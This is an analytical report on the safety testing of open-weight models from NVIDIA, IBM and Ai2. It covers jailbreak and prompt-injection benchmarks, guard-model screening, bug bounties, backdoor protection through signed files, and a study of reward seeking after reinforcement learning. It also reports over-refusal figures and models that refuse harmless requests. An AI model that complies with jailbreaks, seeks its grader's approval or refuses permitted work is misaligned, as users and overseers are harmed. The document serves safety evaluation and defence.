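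NVIDIA takes the same view of responsibility in its public FAQ. It says open models can be safe when teams evaluate the full system, apply controls and keep checking how it behaves. For audits, it recommends testing for prompt injection, data leakage, jailbreaks, bias and changes in behaviour after customisation, among other things. NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* argues that safety depends on permissions, guardrails, logs and other parts of the system around the model, not just on whether the weights are open.

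The law firm Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights* (2026) warns that an organisation that runs an open-weight model becomes responsible for access controls, monitoring, safeguards against inappropriate content and the handling of vulnerabilities. The organisation also loses the updates that the seller of a hosted model would provide, as NVIDIA's *What are the benefits and downsides of open models* acknowledges.

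Much of this is sensible. NVIDIA can't test a bank's customer database or know which tools a hospital will connect to Nemotron. Those companies will also change the model, so the original test results may no longer apply. The case is weaker for faults already in the released weights, because every customer would have to find the same fault separately, and many will skip the test. If a profiling test costs $5,000 in staff time and 500 companies each run it, they spend $2.5 million in total to learn something NVIDIA could have published for $5,000.

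NVIDIA advises teams to review model cards and evaluation results before deployment, which helps only if those documents contain relevant results. A customer could have learned about the risk of jailbreaks from the 2024 report, but not from the main results table for Super.

The guidance also assumes that the deploying company wants the model to be safe. Someone who downloads Nemotron to plan an attack is both the deployer and the attacker, and won't run Model Risk Bench to find and fix faults. Only tests that the developer runs before release can affect that kind of misuse.

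### Scale AI's experiments

Scale AI published the first detailed results for these risk areas on Nemotron 3.5 in *Hardening Nemotron at the Model Layer* (December 2026). Scale AI works with NVIDIA and sells post-training to companies and governments. Poor scores before training and good scores afterwards would make its service look valuable, and the good scores would also make Nemotron look attractive. The paper is still useful evidence because it gives enough detail and includes some unfavourable results.

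Most of the tests pair requests a model should decline with similar requests it should complete. "Thinking on" means the model writes out its reasoning before it answers.

| Measure | Model | Before training | After training | Better result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FORTRESS risk score, thinking on | Lightning | 25.8 | 15.3 | Lower |
| FORTRESS risk score, thinking off | Lightning | 56.4 | 38.1 | Lower |
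| FORTRESS over-refusal, thinking on | Lightning | 8.0% | 12.5% | Lower |
| Profiling requests declined | Bolt | 8% | 59% | Higher |
| Lawful versions completed | Bolt | 99.8% | 99.8% | Higher |
| Token-wasting instructions ignored | Bolt | 47% | 93% | Higher |

#### Dangerous requests on FORTRESS

FORTRESS is Scale's benchmark for risks to national security and public safety. It has 500 dangerous prompts and 500 harmless ones that look similar. Scale trained Lightning in stages, starting with supervised fine-tuning on dangerous, borderline and harmless prompts written by Scale's red team, then using artificial tasks, reasoning examples and direct preference optimisation.

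With thinking on, the first stage alone lowered the risk score by five points, to 20.8, and caused no extra refusals. Further training lowered the score to 15.3 but raised Lightning's refusal rate on harmless requests from 8.0% to 12.5%, or about 22 more refusals on 500 prompts. Lightning's accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, the science benchmark, didn't fall. So the first stage seems to have been a clear improvement, while the later ones involved a trade-off that some customers might reject.

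Turning thinking on or off affected the risk score more than the training did. Before Scale's training, Lightning's score was more than twice as high with thinking off as with it on. Even after training, Lightning with thinking off (38.1) did worse than the original model with thinking on (25.8). Many users will turn thinking off to save time and money, so a single safety score for a model with both modes could badly mislead them. Microsoft's report on Phi-4-reasoning-vision has this problem because it combined the two modes in one rate.

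Scale AI's *Scale and NVIDIA Make Open Models Mission-Ready* (2026) reports that unmodified Lightning and Super VL gave fewer harmful responses on FORTRESS than DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM 5.3 Flash. This suggests that NVIDIA's own safety training had some effect. Scale created both FORTRESS and the data for the first stage of training, and the two may share a style or criteria for what counts as dangerous, so Lightning might improve less on a test made by someone else.

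#### Requests to profile people

For the profiling test, Scale wrote 260 requests to score, rank or sort people by traits such as religion or national origin. Each is paired with a lawful version of the same task without the profiling. Other tasks only look like profiling, such as ranking candidates by exam score. The test also changes a name, a stated trait or a school in an otherwise identical file to see whether the model's decision changes.

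Before training, Bolt declined only 8% of the profiling requests, or about 21 of 260. Scale then used reinforcement learning, with a method called group sequence policy optimisation. The model produces a group of answers to the same prompt, and each receives a score. Training compares each answer with the rest of its group:

advantage = (score − group average) ÷ group standard deviation.

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose the model gives four answers to a request to pick out foreign-born candidates. One declines the profiling and scores 1, and the other three comply and score 0. The average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the refusal has an advantage of about +1.7 and each of the other answers has an advantage of about −0.6.

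This helps to explain why the training needed so few resources. Bolt already declined some of these requests, so training only had to strengthen an existing behaviour. If Bolt had never declined, the method would have had nothing to reward. If it had an 8% chance of declining on each attempt, a group of 16 answers, the number NVIDIA used for much of its own reinforcement learning on Super, would contain at least one refusal about 74% of the time.

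After training, Bolt declined 59% of the 260 profiling requests, up from 8%. Chance could easily move the 59% figure by about six percentage points, but it can't explain a rise that large. Bolt also declined 54% of requests about tenant screening and enforcement, two areas that Scale had left out of the training data, so it had learned something more general than a list of forbidden hiring questions. Scale found that the training also made Bolt refuse slightly more harmless requests on one benchmark and leave slightly more questions unanswered on another. Bolt still failed to decline about 107 of the 260 profiling requests, so a company couldn't rely on this training alone to comply with discrimination law.

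#### Wasted text and missing facts

Scale AI also trained Bolt to ignore instructions that attackers plant to waste tokens. Bolt ignored 93% of them after the training, up from 47%, and the company reports that the cost of running the model fell by more than 70%. A customer would have a financial reason to want this fix even if they didn't care about safety.

Scale reports overreliance results only for the original Lightning, which pointed out a missing fact 86% of the time with thinking on and 37% with thinking off. Guessing instead could cause harm, for example when a user asks whether two medicines are safe together but names only one. Scale suggests that further training could reduce the gap between the modes, but gives no results for such training.

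### Whether NVIDIA could have done this before release

The profiling training used 27 GPU-hours, meaning the equivalent of one chip running for 27 hours, at a cost of about $186. NVIDIA's own work on Super gives a sense of how little this is:

| Task | GPU-hours |
|---|---|
| Scale's profiling training for Bolt | 27 |
| NVIDIA's first step in compressing one candidate version of Super | About 27 |
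| NVIDIA's further training of one compressed candidate, for 200 rounds | About 2,048 |

NVIDIA used about 75 times as much computing to recover small losses of accuracy in one compressed version as Scale used on the profiling problem, though the comparison is rough because the models and possibly the chips differ. Scale also used NVIDIA's own free training software, NeMo RL. The cost of computing therefore can't explain why NVIDIA released Bolt in the state it did.

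The $186 doesn't include the human work, which probably cost far more. Someone had to define profiling, write each request and its lawful counterpart, decide how to score the answers and check for side effects. If each of the 260 pairs took an expert half an hour at $100 an hour, writing them alone would have cost $13,000. Scale says that some of the risks had no public test, so NVIDIA couldn't have downloaded tests for those. But $13,000 is very little for NVIDIA, which had already built AEGIS for its own models.

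The omission is harder to excuse because Microsoft and NVIDIA published their guidance, which lists profiling as a risk, on 16 October, five days before Briski announced Bolt. NVIDIA therefore knew about this kind of harm before it promoted a model that declined only 8% of such requests in Scale's test. It may not have had a test ready, or it may have decided that customers should deal with the problem.

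*On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) also suggests that such repairs are practical. It describes further training of Nemotron 3 Nano to reduce sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. The researchers checked whether the model had lost ability in science, mathematics or following instructions. As in Scale's work, people outside NVIDIA could change one behaviour without repeating the original training.

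NVIDIA's best defence is that customers need different limits. A defence analyst may need to discuss how an accident at a chemical plant happened, while a school may want its model to avoid the subject. A hospital may have a good reason to sort people by age that an employer doesn't have. Training every model for the most cautious customer would make the models less useful for others, as the rise in over-refusal on FORTRESS shows. NVIDIA also publishes data and recipes so that customers can make their own choices.

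This is a good argument for leaving out the later stages of Scale's FORTRESS training, but a much less convincing one for leaving out the first stage, which lowered risk without adding refusals, or the profiling training, which left 99.8% of the lawful tasks intact. Few legitimate customers need a model that guesses which job candidates are foreign-born. NVIDIA could also have met different needs by publishing two versions. It already released Lightning and Super as nine downloads, including base models, compressed versions and add-ons for speed.

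NVIDIA has to choose some default, and many customers will never change it. A lenient default leaves small companies with weaker protection if they lack the time or skill for post-training. Specialists who need fewer refusals would have to do extra work under a stricter default, but they are more likely to know how. Neither default would stop a determined attacker. The stricter one would mainly help people whose employer, landlord or insurer uses Nemotron without testing it, and who have no say in the choice of model.

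## IBM's certification, bug bounty and test results for Granite

A Granite model must average at least 0.8 on AttaQ, IBM's own set of adversarial questions, before IBM releases it. IBM holds back any model that scores lower until its safety improves. Microsoft's Phi reports and NVIDIA's Nemotron reports don't give a minimum safety score for release. IBM also offers customers assurance through a certificate for its management of AI, signed model files, and a bug bounty that pays outsiders to find faults. These are useful evidence about IBM's procedures and files, but weaker evidence about how a downloaded Granite model answers a harmful request.

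### Safety training from written policies

IBM has about 80 written policies on how Granite should handle sensitive questions, according to IBM Research's *How IBM Granite became a leader in responsible AI*. For each policy, researchers use software to generate questions with suitable answers, and the model learns from these when to help and when to decline. IBM also filters hate speech, profanity and pirated content out of the pretraining data.

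The safety team decides which examples to generate next by running Granite through current benchmarks and looking for gaps. This is efficient, but as with Microsoft's 75% figure for Phi-3, a better result afterwards may partly reflect training aimed at the test. IBM researcher Marina Danilevsky says synthetic data works well when examples need to vary only slightly, but more diverse examples require people.

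Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report*, a collection of IBM's answers to a 100-item survey in 2025, adds that IBM addressed safety during supervised fine-tuning. IBM generated its synthetic data with several models, including Microsoft's Phi-3.5-MoE, so Granite may have picked up some of Phi's behavior.

### The release threshold and the scores behind it

The survey answers include these AttaQ scores for the 8-billion-parameter Granite 3.0 model:

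| Harm | Score (higher is better) |
|---|---|
| Deception | 0.87 |
| Harmful information | 0.86 |
| Violence | 0.86 |
| Explicit content | 0.85 |
| Discrimination | 0.85 |
| Substance abuse | 0.84 |
| Leaking personal information | 0.81 |

The average is about 0.85, so the model passed. IBM doesn't explain in its answers how it calculates the scores, and 0.85 doesn't necessarily mean that 85% of the replies were safe. IBM also gives no reason for choosing 0.8 as the threshold.

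Because the threshold applies to the average, a model can pass with one serious weakness. The score for leaking personal information could have fallen to 0.47 with the other six unchanged, and the model would still have averaged 0.8. IBM could prevent this by setting a minimum score for each harm, which would require no new tests because it already calculates the scores separately.

The seven harms don't include weapons or cyberattacks as separate categories, although "harmful information" may cover some questions about them. IBM's threshold therefore constrains offensive and harmful chat, but there is little sign that it constrains the release of a model with dangerous technical skills.

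The survey covered Granite 3.3 as IBM's flagship, but the scores for each type of harm are for the older Granite 3.0. Elsewhere in its answers, IBM lists an AttaQ score of 8.15, which makes no sense on a scale where 0.8 is a pass. It is probably a misprint, but a customer can't tell what the correct score is.

IBM paid two outside companies to attack selected models before release. Robust Intelligence supplied an automated tool, and HiddenLayer tested Granite's vision model by hand. IBM had no control over their results, which makes the tests more credible. But the companies report to IBM, and IBM's survey answers don't include what they found.

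### Less detail for newer and smaller models

According to *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), the Granite 3.0 family also included models with only 1 billion to 3 billion parameters. IBM gave the survey no scores for these models by type of harm, and results for a large model don't necessarily apply to a smaller one. For example, Phi-3-mini and Phi-3-small refused very different shares of the unsafe XSTest prompts after the same safety process.

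Soule and Bergmann write in *IBM Granite 4.0* that IBM used the same post-training methods for every size released in October 2025, and that the data included safety and cybersecurity. They report scores for following instructions and using tools, but none for safety, and refer readers to the model cards for further results. Later that month IBM released the Nano models, which have 350 million to 1.5 billion parameters and can run on a device or in a browser, according to SiliconANGLE's *IBM releases small open-source Granite 4 models for mobile devices and browsers* (2025).

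Training differs more by size in Granite 4.2, the newest set of language models, from August 2026. According to IBM Research's *Granite 4.2 brings native reasoning to enterprise agents*, all three sizes went through a first stage of reinforcement learning, and the 8B and 30B models went through a further stage on tasks such as software engineering and search. A safety result for the 30B model would therefore be a poor substitute for testing the 3B model. The announcement gives no safety scores for any of the three.

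These models also have more abilities relevant to hacking than Granite 3.0 did. In *IBM releases Granite 4.2*, van Weelie (2026) reports that the 30B model scored 57.00 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software. The score is a good reason to run an inexpensive test of hacking ability, although fixing a fault isn't the same as exploiting one. IBM is also working with the company Hirundo on "unlearning", which aims to reduce unwanted answers without retraining the whole model.

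IBM's published safety check for its speech model is hard to interpret. In *Granite-speech* (2025), researchers gave the model harmful written instructions, including some from AttaQ, along with audio clips. When the audio was faint noise, the model always repeated the instruction word for word. When the audio contained speech, the model repeated the instruction and then transcribed the speech. The researchers concluded that the model had kept the strong refusal behaviour of the underlying text model.

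But the model repeated the requests rather than refusing them, and it may have treated everything as text to copy. The safety section doesn't describe any tests with harmless instructions, which could have revealed this, or give the number of trials. The result does show that the model didn't carry out these particular instructions, which matters most.

The newest Granite release is a vision model. Local Model Watch's *「granite-vision-5.0-4b-GGUF」4Bの文書理解ビジョン言語モデル* (2026) reported on 2 December that IBM had published a compressed version of Granite Vision 5.0, a document-reading model that needs only about 4 gigabytes of graphics memory. AttaQ scores for an older text model don't measure how Granite Vision 5.0 responds to a harmful instruction hidden in a scanned invoice.

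### How Granite Guardian screens prompts and answers

Much of IBM's case for safety depends on Granite Guardian, its separate guard model. Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues (2024), in *Granite Guardian*, describe the first versions, which IBM made by fine-tuning Granite 3.0 models with 2 billion and 8 billion parameters. The screening works in three steps:

1. An application sends Guardian a prompt, or a prompt and the main model's answer, and specifies the risk to look for.
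2. Guardian replies "Yes" if it detects the risk or "No" if it doesn't, with a confidence score for each.
3. The application decides what to do, such as blocking the answer or alerting a person.

The risks include violence, social bias, sexual content and jailbreaks, and users can define their own. Guardian can also check whether an answer matches the documents given to the main model. In one example, a document says an Andy Warhol film was first shown in July 1964. The answer gives December 1922, which the document lists as another man's date of birth. Guardian should flag it as ungrounded. Companies that use Granite to search their own files may encounter this kind of mistake more often than hate speech.

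For training, three people independently labelled each of 7,000 pairs of prompts and answers. A later round concentrated on 1,000 cases that were difficult for an early version of Guardian. The labellers agreed least about jailbreaks, which disguise harmful requests as innocent ones. All 18 labellers listed in the paper lived in the United States, so Guardian may be less reliable on insults and stereotypes from other countries.

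Padhi and colleagues report that Guardian scores an AUC (area under the ROC curve) of 0.871 for detecting harmful content and 0.854 for detecting problems with answers based on documents. An AUC of 0.871 means that Guardian gives a randomly chosen harmful item a higher risk score than a randomly chosen harmless one about 87% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The share of harmful messages that Guardian catches depends on the confidence level at which the application blocks a message, so AUC alone doesn't determine it. With an AUC of 0.871, one setting might catch 70% of harmful messages and wrongly flag 15% of harmless ones. If a company receives 10,000 messages and 100 are harmful, Guardian would catch 70 of them and flag 1,485 harmless ones. Ordinary business messages are probably easier to classify than benchmark prompts, so the real number of false alarms should be lower, but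 a company still needs to test its setting on its own messages.

IBM Research's *IBM further strengthens Granite for enterprise deployment with HackerOne* reports a much more impressive result for Granite and Guardian together, with jailbreaks succeeding only 0.03% of the time on HarmBench, a public red-teaming benchmark. An attack has to get past both Granite's refusals and Guardian, so a low combined rate is plausible. If 3% of attacks worked on Granite alone, for instance, Guardian would have to stop 99% of those to reach 0.03%. The announcement doesn't give the rate for Granite alone, so it's impossible to tell from it how much of the protection comes from Guardian.

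People who download Granite need the missing number because Guardian is a separate download that anyone can leave out. An honest developer might omit it just to save memory. The smaller of the original Guardian models is nearly six times the size of the smallest Nano model, so adding it to a phone or browser application could defeat the purpose of using Nano.

### The bug bounty with HackerOne

In 2025, IBM announced a bug bounty of up to $100,000 with HackerOne, a company that organises outside security testing. Invited researchers work in a setting similar to a company's own system and try to make Granite behave in ways IBM didn't intend. IBM pays for successful attacks within the program's scope.

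The $100,000 is the maximum for the whole program, and neither IBM nor HackerOne gave a maximum for a single report in its announcement. IBM estimated that Granite 3 8B cost $10 million to build, so the entire bounty equals 1% of the cost of one model. The money could still pay for a lot of testing if IBM pays a few hundred dollars for each jailbreak, but it may not attract someone who has found a serious one.

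Guardian is switched on during the tests. IBM Research argues that finding a jailbreak Guardian already stops isn't much use, because IBM expects companies to run Granite and Guardian together. This is reasonable for a bank's customer service system, where the bank wants to know what gets through. But the tests exclude the case that matters most for deliberate misuse, in which someone runs Granite alone. A researcher who got Granite to write malware, but only with Guardian off, would have found what an attacker needs and might not qualify for a reward.

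A lack of findings is more reassuring if many skilled researchers spent a long time looking. HackerOne and IBM announced the program before testing began, so their announcements contain no findings, and the Granite 4.2 announcement the following August doesn't mention the bounty. IBM planned to turn successful attacks into synthetic training data, so later Granite models could improve without outsiders learning how many jailbreaks researchers had found.

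### What the ISO certificate covers

ISO/IEC 42001 is a 2023 international standard for how an organisation manages AI. IBM's certificate covers its management system for Granite language models, meaning the policies, practices and safeguards it uses to develop and release them. Gauthier and Leist report in *IBM becomes first major open-source AI model developer to earn ISO 42001* that the audit firm Schellman completed the process in under three months and found no departures from the standard (non-conformities).

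Schellman examined IBM's governance policies, data practices and technical safeguards. IBM also gave the auditor direct access to the training data, which the public doesn't have. Because the audit went beyond IBM's marketing claims, it makes the company's account of its procedures more believable.

The certificate shows that IBM has a system that meets the standard, but certification does not test Granite's answers. An auditor could check, for example, that IBM requires an AttaQ test before each release, keeps the results and has someone responsible for acting on a failure. IBM could pass these checks with a threshold of 0.8 or 0.6, and a model could meet either threshold and still give bad medical advice.

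IBM sometimes blurs this distinction. Soule and Bergmann call Granite 4.0 "the world's first open models to receive ISO 42001 certification", and write that organisations can confidently use the models in high-stakes settings. To draw that conclusion, a hospital would need to know how often Granite makes dangerous mistakes on the hospital's own tasks, which an audit of IBM's management doesn't measure.

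In IBM's *granite 4 bets big on small models*, Soule hopes companies will trust that the guarantees behind IBM's products also apply to its open models. At least one important guarantee does not apply to downloaded copies, because IBM covers customers without limit against claims that Granite's output infringes intellectual property only when they use the model on its watsonx.ai platform.

The certificate also applies only to language models, so a company that wants to use Granite's vision or speech models should check whether the audit covered them.

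### What a signature proves

IBM began signing its model files with Granite 4.0. In outline, a digital signature works like this:

1. IBM calculates a short code, called a hash, from the contents of the model's files. Changing even one number in the weights would change the hash.
2. IBM signs the hash with a secret key and publishes the signature in a file called model.sig.
3. The user recalculates the hash from the downloaded files and checks it against the signature and IBM's identity.

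If the check succeeds, the files have not changed since IBM signed them. This protects a company against a copy in which someone has weakened the model's refusals or hidden a backdoor. IBM's *Granite trust, safety and security* gives separate instructions for models up to 4.2 and for those from 5.0 onwards, and describes signing as an experimental feature that may change.

IBM's signature covers a model with whatever faults it has, so it isn't evidence that the model is safe. It also protects only people who check it. Someone who removes Granite's refusals for their own use has no reason to verify the altered copy. If a third party compresses a model to fit on a laptop, IBM's signature for the original doesn't match the compressed copy, so the people most likely to use small models may often end up with copies they can't check this way.

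### A transparency score of 95 out of 100

IBM's strongest outside endorsement is its score in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), which rated 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no items about how they build, test and distribute their models. IBM got 95, the highest score in the index's three editions, while the average was about 41.

The score doesn't show how IBM compares with the developers of Phi, Nemotron and OLMo, because Microsoft and NVIDIA declined to take part and the researchers left out non-profits such as Ai2. IBM's own progress is also hard to measure. Nemko Digital's *the transparency divergence in ai* describes a sharp rise from 64 in 2024, but Wan and colleagues replaced 55 of the 100 items between the two editions and kept only 9 unchanged.

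Still, IBM disclosed information that most companies don't. It was one of four companies that tested for risks before release and published the results at release, and the only one whose risk tests outsiders could reproduce. Anyone can download the AttaQ questions and run them on Granite, with or without Guardian.

The index rewards disclosure, however, and a company can disclose an inadequate process. IBM received a point for each of these answers:

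| Subject | IBM's answer | Evidence still needed |
|---|---|---|
| Risks considered | Seven kinds of harm | Whether these are the right seven |
| Release threshold | An AttaQ average of 0.8 | Why a model that scores 0.8 is safe enough |
| Outside red teaming | The names of two companies and the terms of their work | What they found |
| Effect of safety training | IBM doesn't measure risk before this training | Whether the training works, and how well |

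A company could even have earned the point for thresholds by stating that it had none. That makes sense in a measure of openness, because customers benefit from knowing whether a company has thresholds, but it means a high total doesn't measure safety.

The last row shows how easily readers can confuse the two. IBM explained that before safety training Granite is only a base model, which isn't suitable for the usual tests. The scorers accepted this and awarded the point. Wan and colleagues then counted IBM as one of three companies that disclose evaluations of how well their safeguards work, although IBM had disclosed only why it hadn't done such an evaluation.

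IBM's explanation isn't fully convincing either. IBM could test it by training a second copy of the base model on the same instruction data without the safety examples, then giving both copies the AttaQ questions. Microsoft made a similar comparison for Phi-3 with its own prompts. IBM puts the cost of all the post-training and related experiments for Granite 3 8B at about $2 million, so it should be able to afford one more fine-tuned copy.

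## Ai2's fully open record and safety tests for OLMo

Ai2 lets anyone see OLMo's training data, whereas IBM let its auditor see Granite's. With Olmo 3, Ai2 published the data, code, training logs and intermediate versions from every stage, so outsiders can investigate both whether a model misbehaves and why. Ai2 also reports a test of dangerous knowledge. Microsoft's Phi safety sections, NVIDIA's main results table for Super and IBM's release threshold don't include one. However, Ai2's account of the safety tests doesn't give a score that a model must reach before release, and many of its releases are base models with no safety training.

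### What outsiders can check

| Ai2 releases | Outsiders can check |
|---|---|
| About 6 trillion tokens of pretraining data, and the 9 trillion it selected them from | Whether a dangerous document was in the data, and what Ai2 left out |
| Post-training data, called Dolci | Which requests the model learned to refuse, and from which answers |
| Intermediate versions | When a behaviour appeared |
| Training code and logs | Whether changing one step changes the behaviour |
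| Evaluation code | Whether the published scores are right |

Because Olmo 3's training data is public, readers can search it for dangerous biology papers instead of relying on a developer's claim in a model card that such papers were filtered out.

Researchers have used the intermediate versions to study how training changes a model. Ai2 describes a team that restarted OLMo's training from early, middle and late versions, added new information about every 100 steps and measured how the model learned it. The same method could show how often a model must see a hazardous instruction before it can repeat it. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) compared versions of Olmo 3 from before and after reinforcement learning to test whether this training had taught the model to please its grader rather than do the task. An effect that Apollo Research and OpenAI had reported did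 not appear in Olmo 3. This course project is modest evidence, but it was possible because Ai2 had published both versions.

### Tracing an answer to its training text

Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, introduced a tool that finds parts of a model's answer that also appear word for word in its training data. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives an example in which a model answers a question about the singer Celine Dion. The tool works in four steps:

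1. It splits the answer into tokens.
2. From the start of each word, it looks for the longest run of tokens that also occurs in the training data.
3. It adjusts the ends of each match so that they don't cut a word in half.
4. It drops any match that lies inside a longer one.

To avoid reading trillions of tokens for every search, the tool uses a suffix array, an index that lists every position in the data in alphabetical order of the text that follows it. Because the list is sorted, each comparison halves the part left to search, so finding a phrase among 6 trillion positions takes about log₂(6 × 10¹²) ≈ 42 steps.

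One match in the example, "Charlemagne, Quebec, Canada, Dion began", almost certainly comes from a biography of Dion. Another, "performing at a young age and gained", could come from an article about almost any singer. A match is better evidence of its source when its wording is long and unusual.

Suppose OLMo gives accurate instructions for making a toxic gas. If OLMoTrace matches a long passage to the training data, researchers can open the original document and work out why Ai2's filters let it through. The information may still be in the data in different words even if OLMoTrace finds no match. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found this weakness in computer code, where every renamed variable breaks a match. For passages longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace was much worse than a competing tool at ranking the true source first. Someone checking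 whether OLMo had copied malware could easily miss it if the model had changed the names in the code.

### How Ai2 trains OLMo to refuse

OLMo's safety training comes from Tülu 3, Ai2's published method for post-training. In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) treat safety as one of several core skills, alongside others such as mathematics and coding. They trained Meta's Llama 3.1 base models with supervised fine-tuning, then direct preference optimisation, then reinforcement learning that gives a reward only when a program verifies that the answer is correct. The 8-billion-parameter version averaged 85.5 on six safety tests, compared with 75.2 for Meta's own post-trained version of the same base model. This is good evidence that the method works, at least on those tests.

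For Olmo 3, Ai2 reused the Tülu 3 safety prompts. The fine-tuning data for the 7B reasoning model included 89,642 of them, about 4% of the total, from three datasets:

- **WildJailbreak** (41,100 prompts) comes from WildTeaming, a method that collects jailbreak tactics from real conversations with chatbots and combines them into new attacks. It also contains harmless requests that look like attacks, so that the model doesn't learn to refuse anything unusual.
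- **WildGuardMix** (38,315 prompts) is the data behind WildGuard, Ai2's guard model. WildGuard judges whether a prompt is harmful, whether the response is harmful and whether the response is a refusal. The last two can differ, because a model can answer a harmful prompt safely without refusing.
- **CoCoNot** (10,227 prompts) contains requests that a model should not simply carry out.

Ai2 used the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 to write the reasoning and answers for these prompts. If R1 complied with a harmful request, training on that example would have taught Olmo to comply too. Ai2's filtering statistics show that the subject-specific accuracy check removed nothing from the safety datasets, so some bad examples may have remained. The data is public, so anyone can download it and count them.

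Ai2 also reports how safety training data affects a model's other skills. In one small experiment on a model that answers directly, adding safety examples lowered the score on a coding test from 23.2 to 14.0. In a similar experiment on a reasoning model, adding safety examples slightly raised the average score across nine tests. The effect therefore seems to depend on the rest of the training data.

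### Ten safety tests and their headline average

Lambert and colleagues acknowledged that Tülu 3 had no "unseen" safety test, meaning one that developers don't look at while making training decisions. Ai2 added four such tests for Olmo 3, but the model's headline safety score still averages only the six tests Ai2 used during development.

| Test | Prompts | Subject | In the average? |
|---|---|---|---|
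| HarmBench | 320 | Harmful requests, including cybercrime and chemical or biological harm | Yes |
| DoAnythingNow | 300 | A well-known family of jailbreaks | Yes |
| TrustLLM-JailbreakTrigger | 400 | 13 jailbreak methods | Yes |
| WildGuard-Test | 749 | Adversarial prompts | Yes |
| WildJailbreak-Test | 2,250 | 2,000 disguised harmful requests and 250 harmless ones | Yes |
| XSTest | 450 | 200 unsafe requests and 250 safe ones that look similar | Yes |
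| StrongReject | 2,294 | Requests for forbidden content, most with one of 37 jailbreak techniques | No |
| ToxiGen | 1,400 | Requests for insulting statements about social groups | No |
| WMDP | 734 | Knowledge relevant to biological, chemical and cyber weapons | No |
| BBQ | 4,482 | Stereotypes in multiple-choice answers | No |

Two of the six development tests penalise over-refusal. XSTest counts correct decisions on both safe and unsafe prompts, and the WildJailbreak score gives equal weight to refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. But this isn't enough to stop an overcautious model from scoring well. A model that refused everything would get 100 on the other four tests, 50 on WildJailbreak and about 44 on XSTest:

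(4 × 100 + 50 + 44) ÷ 6 ≈ 82.

That would easily beat the first 32B version of Olmo 3 Think, which scored 68.8. Something close to this happened with K2-V2, another fully open model, which had the highest average (88.5) among the 32B-class reasoning models and their competitors but answered only 5.7% of WildJailbreak's harmless requests. Ai2 publishes the separate scores, so a careful reader can notice this, but separate averages for harmful and harmless requests would be clearer.

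WildGuard grades all six development tests, and the projects behind two of them also supplied training data for OLMo. Ai2 removed training examples that overlapped heavily with test prompts, but the remaining examples may still resemble those prompts in style. The unseen tests are therefore especially useful, except for ToxiGen, on which nearly every model scored close to 100.

### Scores for OLMo 2 and Olmo 3

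All the figures below come from Ai2. The last column is the share of WMDP questions the model answered correctly, so a higher number means more potentially dangerous knowledge. Guessing would give 25%.

| Model | Safety average | Harmful WildJailbreak requests refused | Harmless ones answered | WMDP correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B Instruct | 91.1 | 76.8% | 96.8% | 48.4% |
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct | 87.6 | 69.1% | 98.0% | 54.5% |
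| Granite 3.3 8B | 74.3 | 66.4% | 84.7% | 53.1% |
| OLMo 2 32B Instruct | 84.2 | 50.3% | 99.1% | 57.4% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct | 89.5 | 60.5% | 98.8% | 66.5% |
| Olmo 3 7B Think | 70.7 | 39.0% | 98.8% | 57.3% |
| Nemotron Nano 9B v2 | 72.1 | 28.7% | 97.3% | 61.7% |
| Olmo 3 32B Think | 68.8 | 25.6% | 99.7% | 65.2% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B Think | 83.6 | 71.7% | 92.3% | 67.3% |
| Qwen 3 32B, thinking | 69.0 | 12.6% | 100.0% | 76.0% |

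The Instruct models, which answer without a long chain of reasoning, scored well on safety. Olmo 3 7B Instruct beat IBM's Granite 3.3 by 13 points on the average safety score, but by only 6 points (88.1 to 82.0) on StrongReject, which was not used during development. Its lead may therefore come partly from the use of other safety tests during development. It scored slightly lower on average than the older OLMo 2.

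The reasoning models were much weaker. Olmo 3 32B Think refused only 20.2% of the DoAnythingNow prompts, a family of jailbreaks that was already well known. Ai2 released the model anyway, and three weeks later it released Olmo 3.1 Think, which had gone through more reinforcement learning and refused 54.7%.

It isn't clear why the extra training helped. It used prompts about mathematics, coding, instruction following and general chat, with no separate safety category. Ai2 discusses the gains in reasoning and describes most other scores as largely unchanged, although the safety average rose by almost 15 points. Part of the rise may come from general caution, since the model also answered fewer harmless requests. On BBQ's ambiguous questions, where zero is best, its bias score worsened from 9.2 to 12.3. Because the data and both versions of the model are public, researchers could look for the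 cause of the safety increase.

WMDP is an inexpensive screening test of the kind Microsoft could have run on Phi. The results show that Olmo 3 knows more about these subjects than OLMo 2 did, but less than Qwen 3 32B, which was already available. This is better evidence of low marginal risk than Microsoft's unmeasured statement about Phi-3, but it is still limited, because answering multiple-choice questions is very different from making a weapon. The test counts a refusal or an unclear final answer as wrong, so the scores may understate what a model knows. Ai2 does not say what score would have worried it.

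Since Olmo 3, Ai2 has developed another test, *FairStress*, which it introduced in October 2026 and is adding to its evaluation suite. The test checks for demographic differences in how models defend their decisions, even when the decisions themselves appear fair. The announcement of Ai2's newest models, the Olmicro family, includes no comparable safety scores. Ai2 evaluated these models on a suite for base models that covers multiple-choice questions, reading comprehension, mathematics and coding.

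### Tracing weaker refusals to their cause

Ai2's reports give scores after each stage of post-training, which can reveal damage that the final score alone would not show. Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct refused 83.5% of WildJailbreak's harmful requests after supervised fine-tuning, but only 51.5% after preference training. Meanwhile, the share of harmless requests it answered rose from 86.9% to 99.6%. The headline average fell only from 92.1 to 88.9, so it hardly reflected this trade-off.

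Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, investigated a similar problem in Olmo. Ai2 (2026) recounted in September that preference training had made Olmo more likely to comply with harmful requests, such as requests for dangerous instructions framed as fiction. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* presents a method for predicting, before training, which behaviours a preference dataset will strengthen. Goodfire traced part of the change in Olmo to individual Dolci examples in which the preferred answer encouraged compliance and the rejected one discouraged it.

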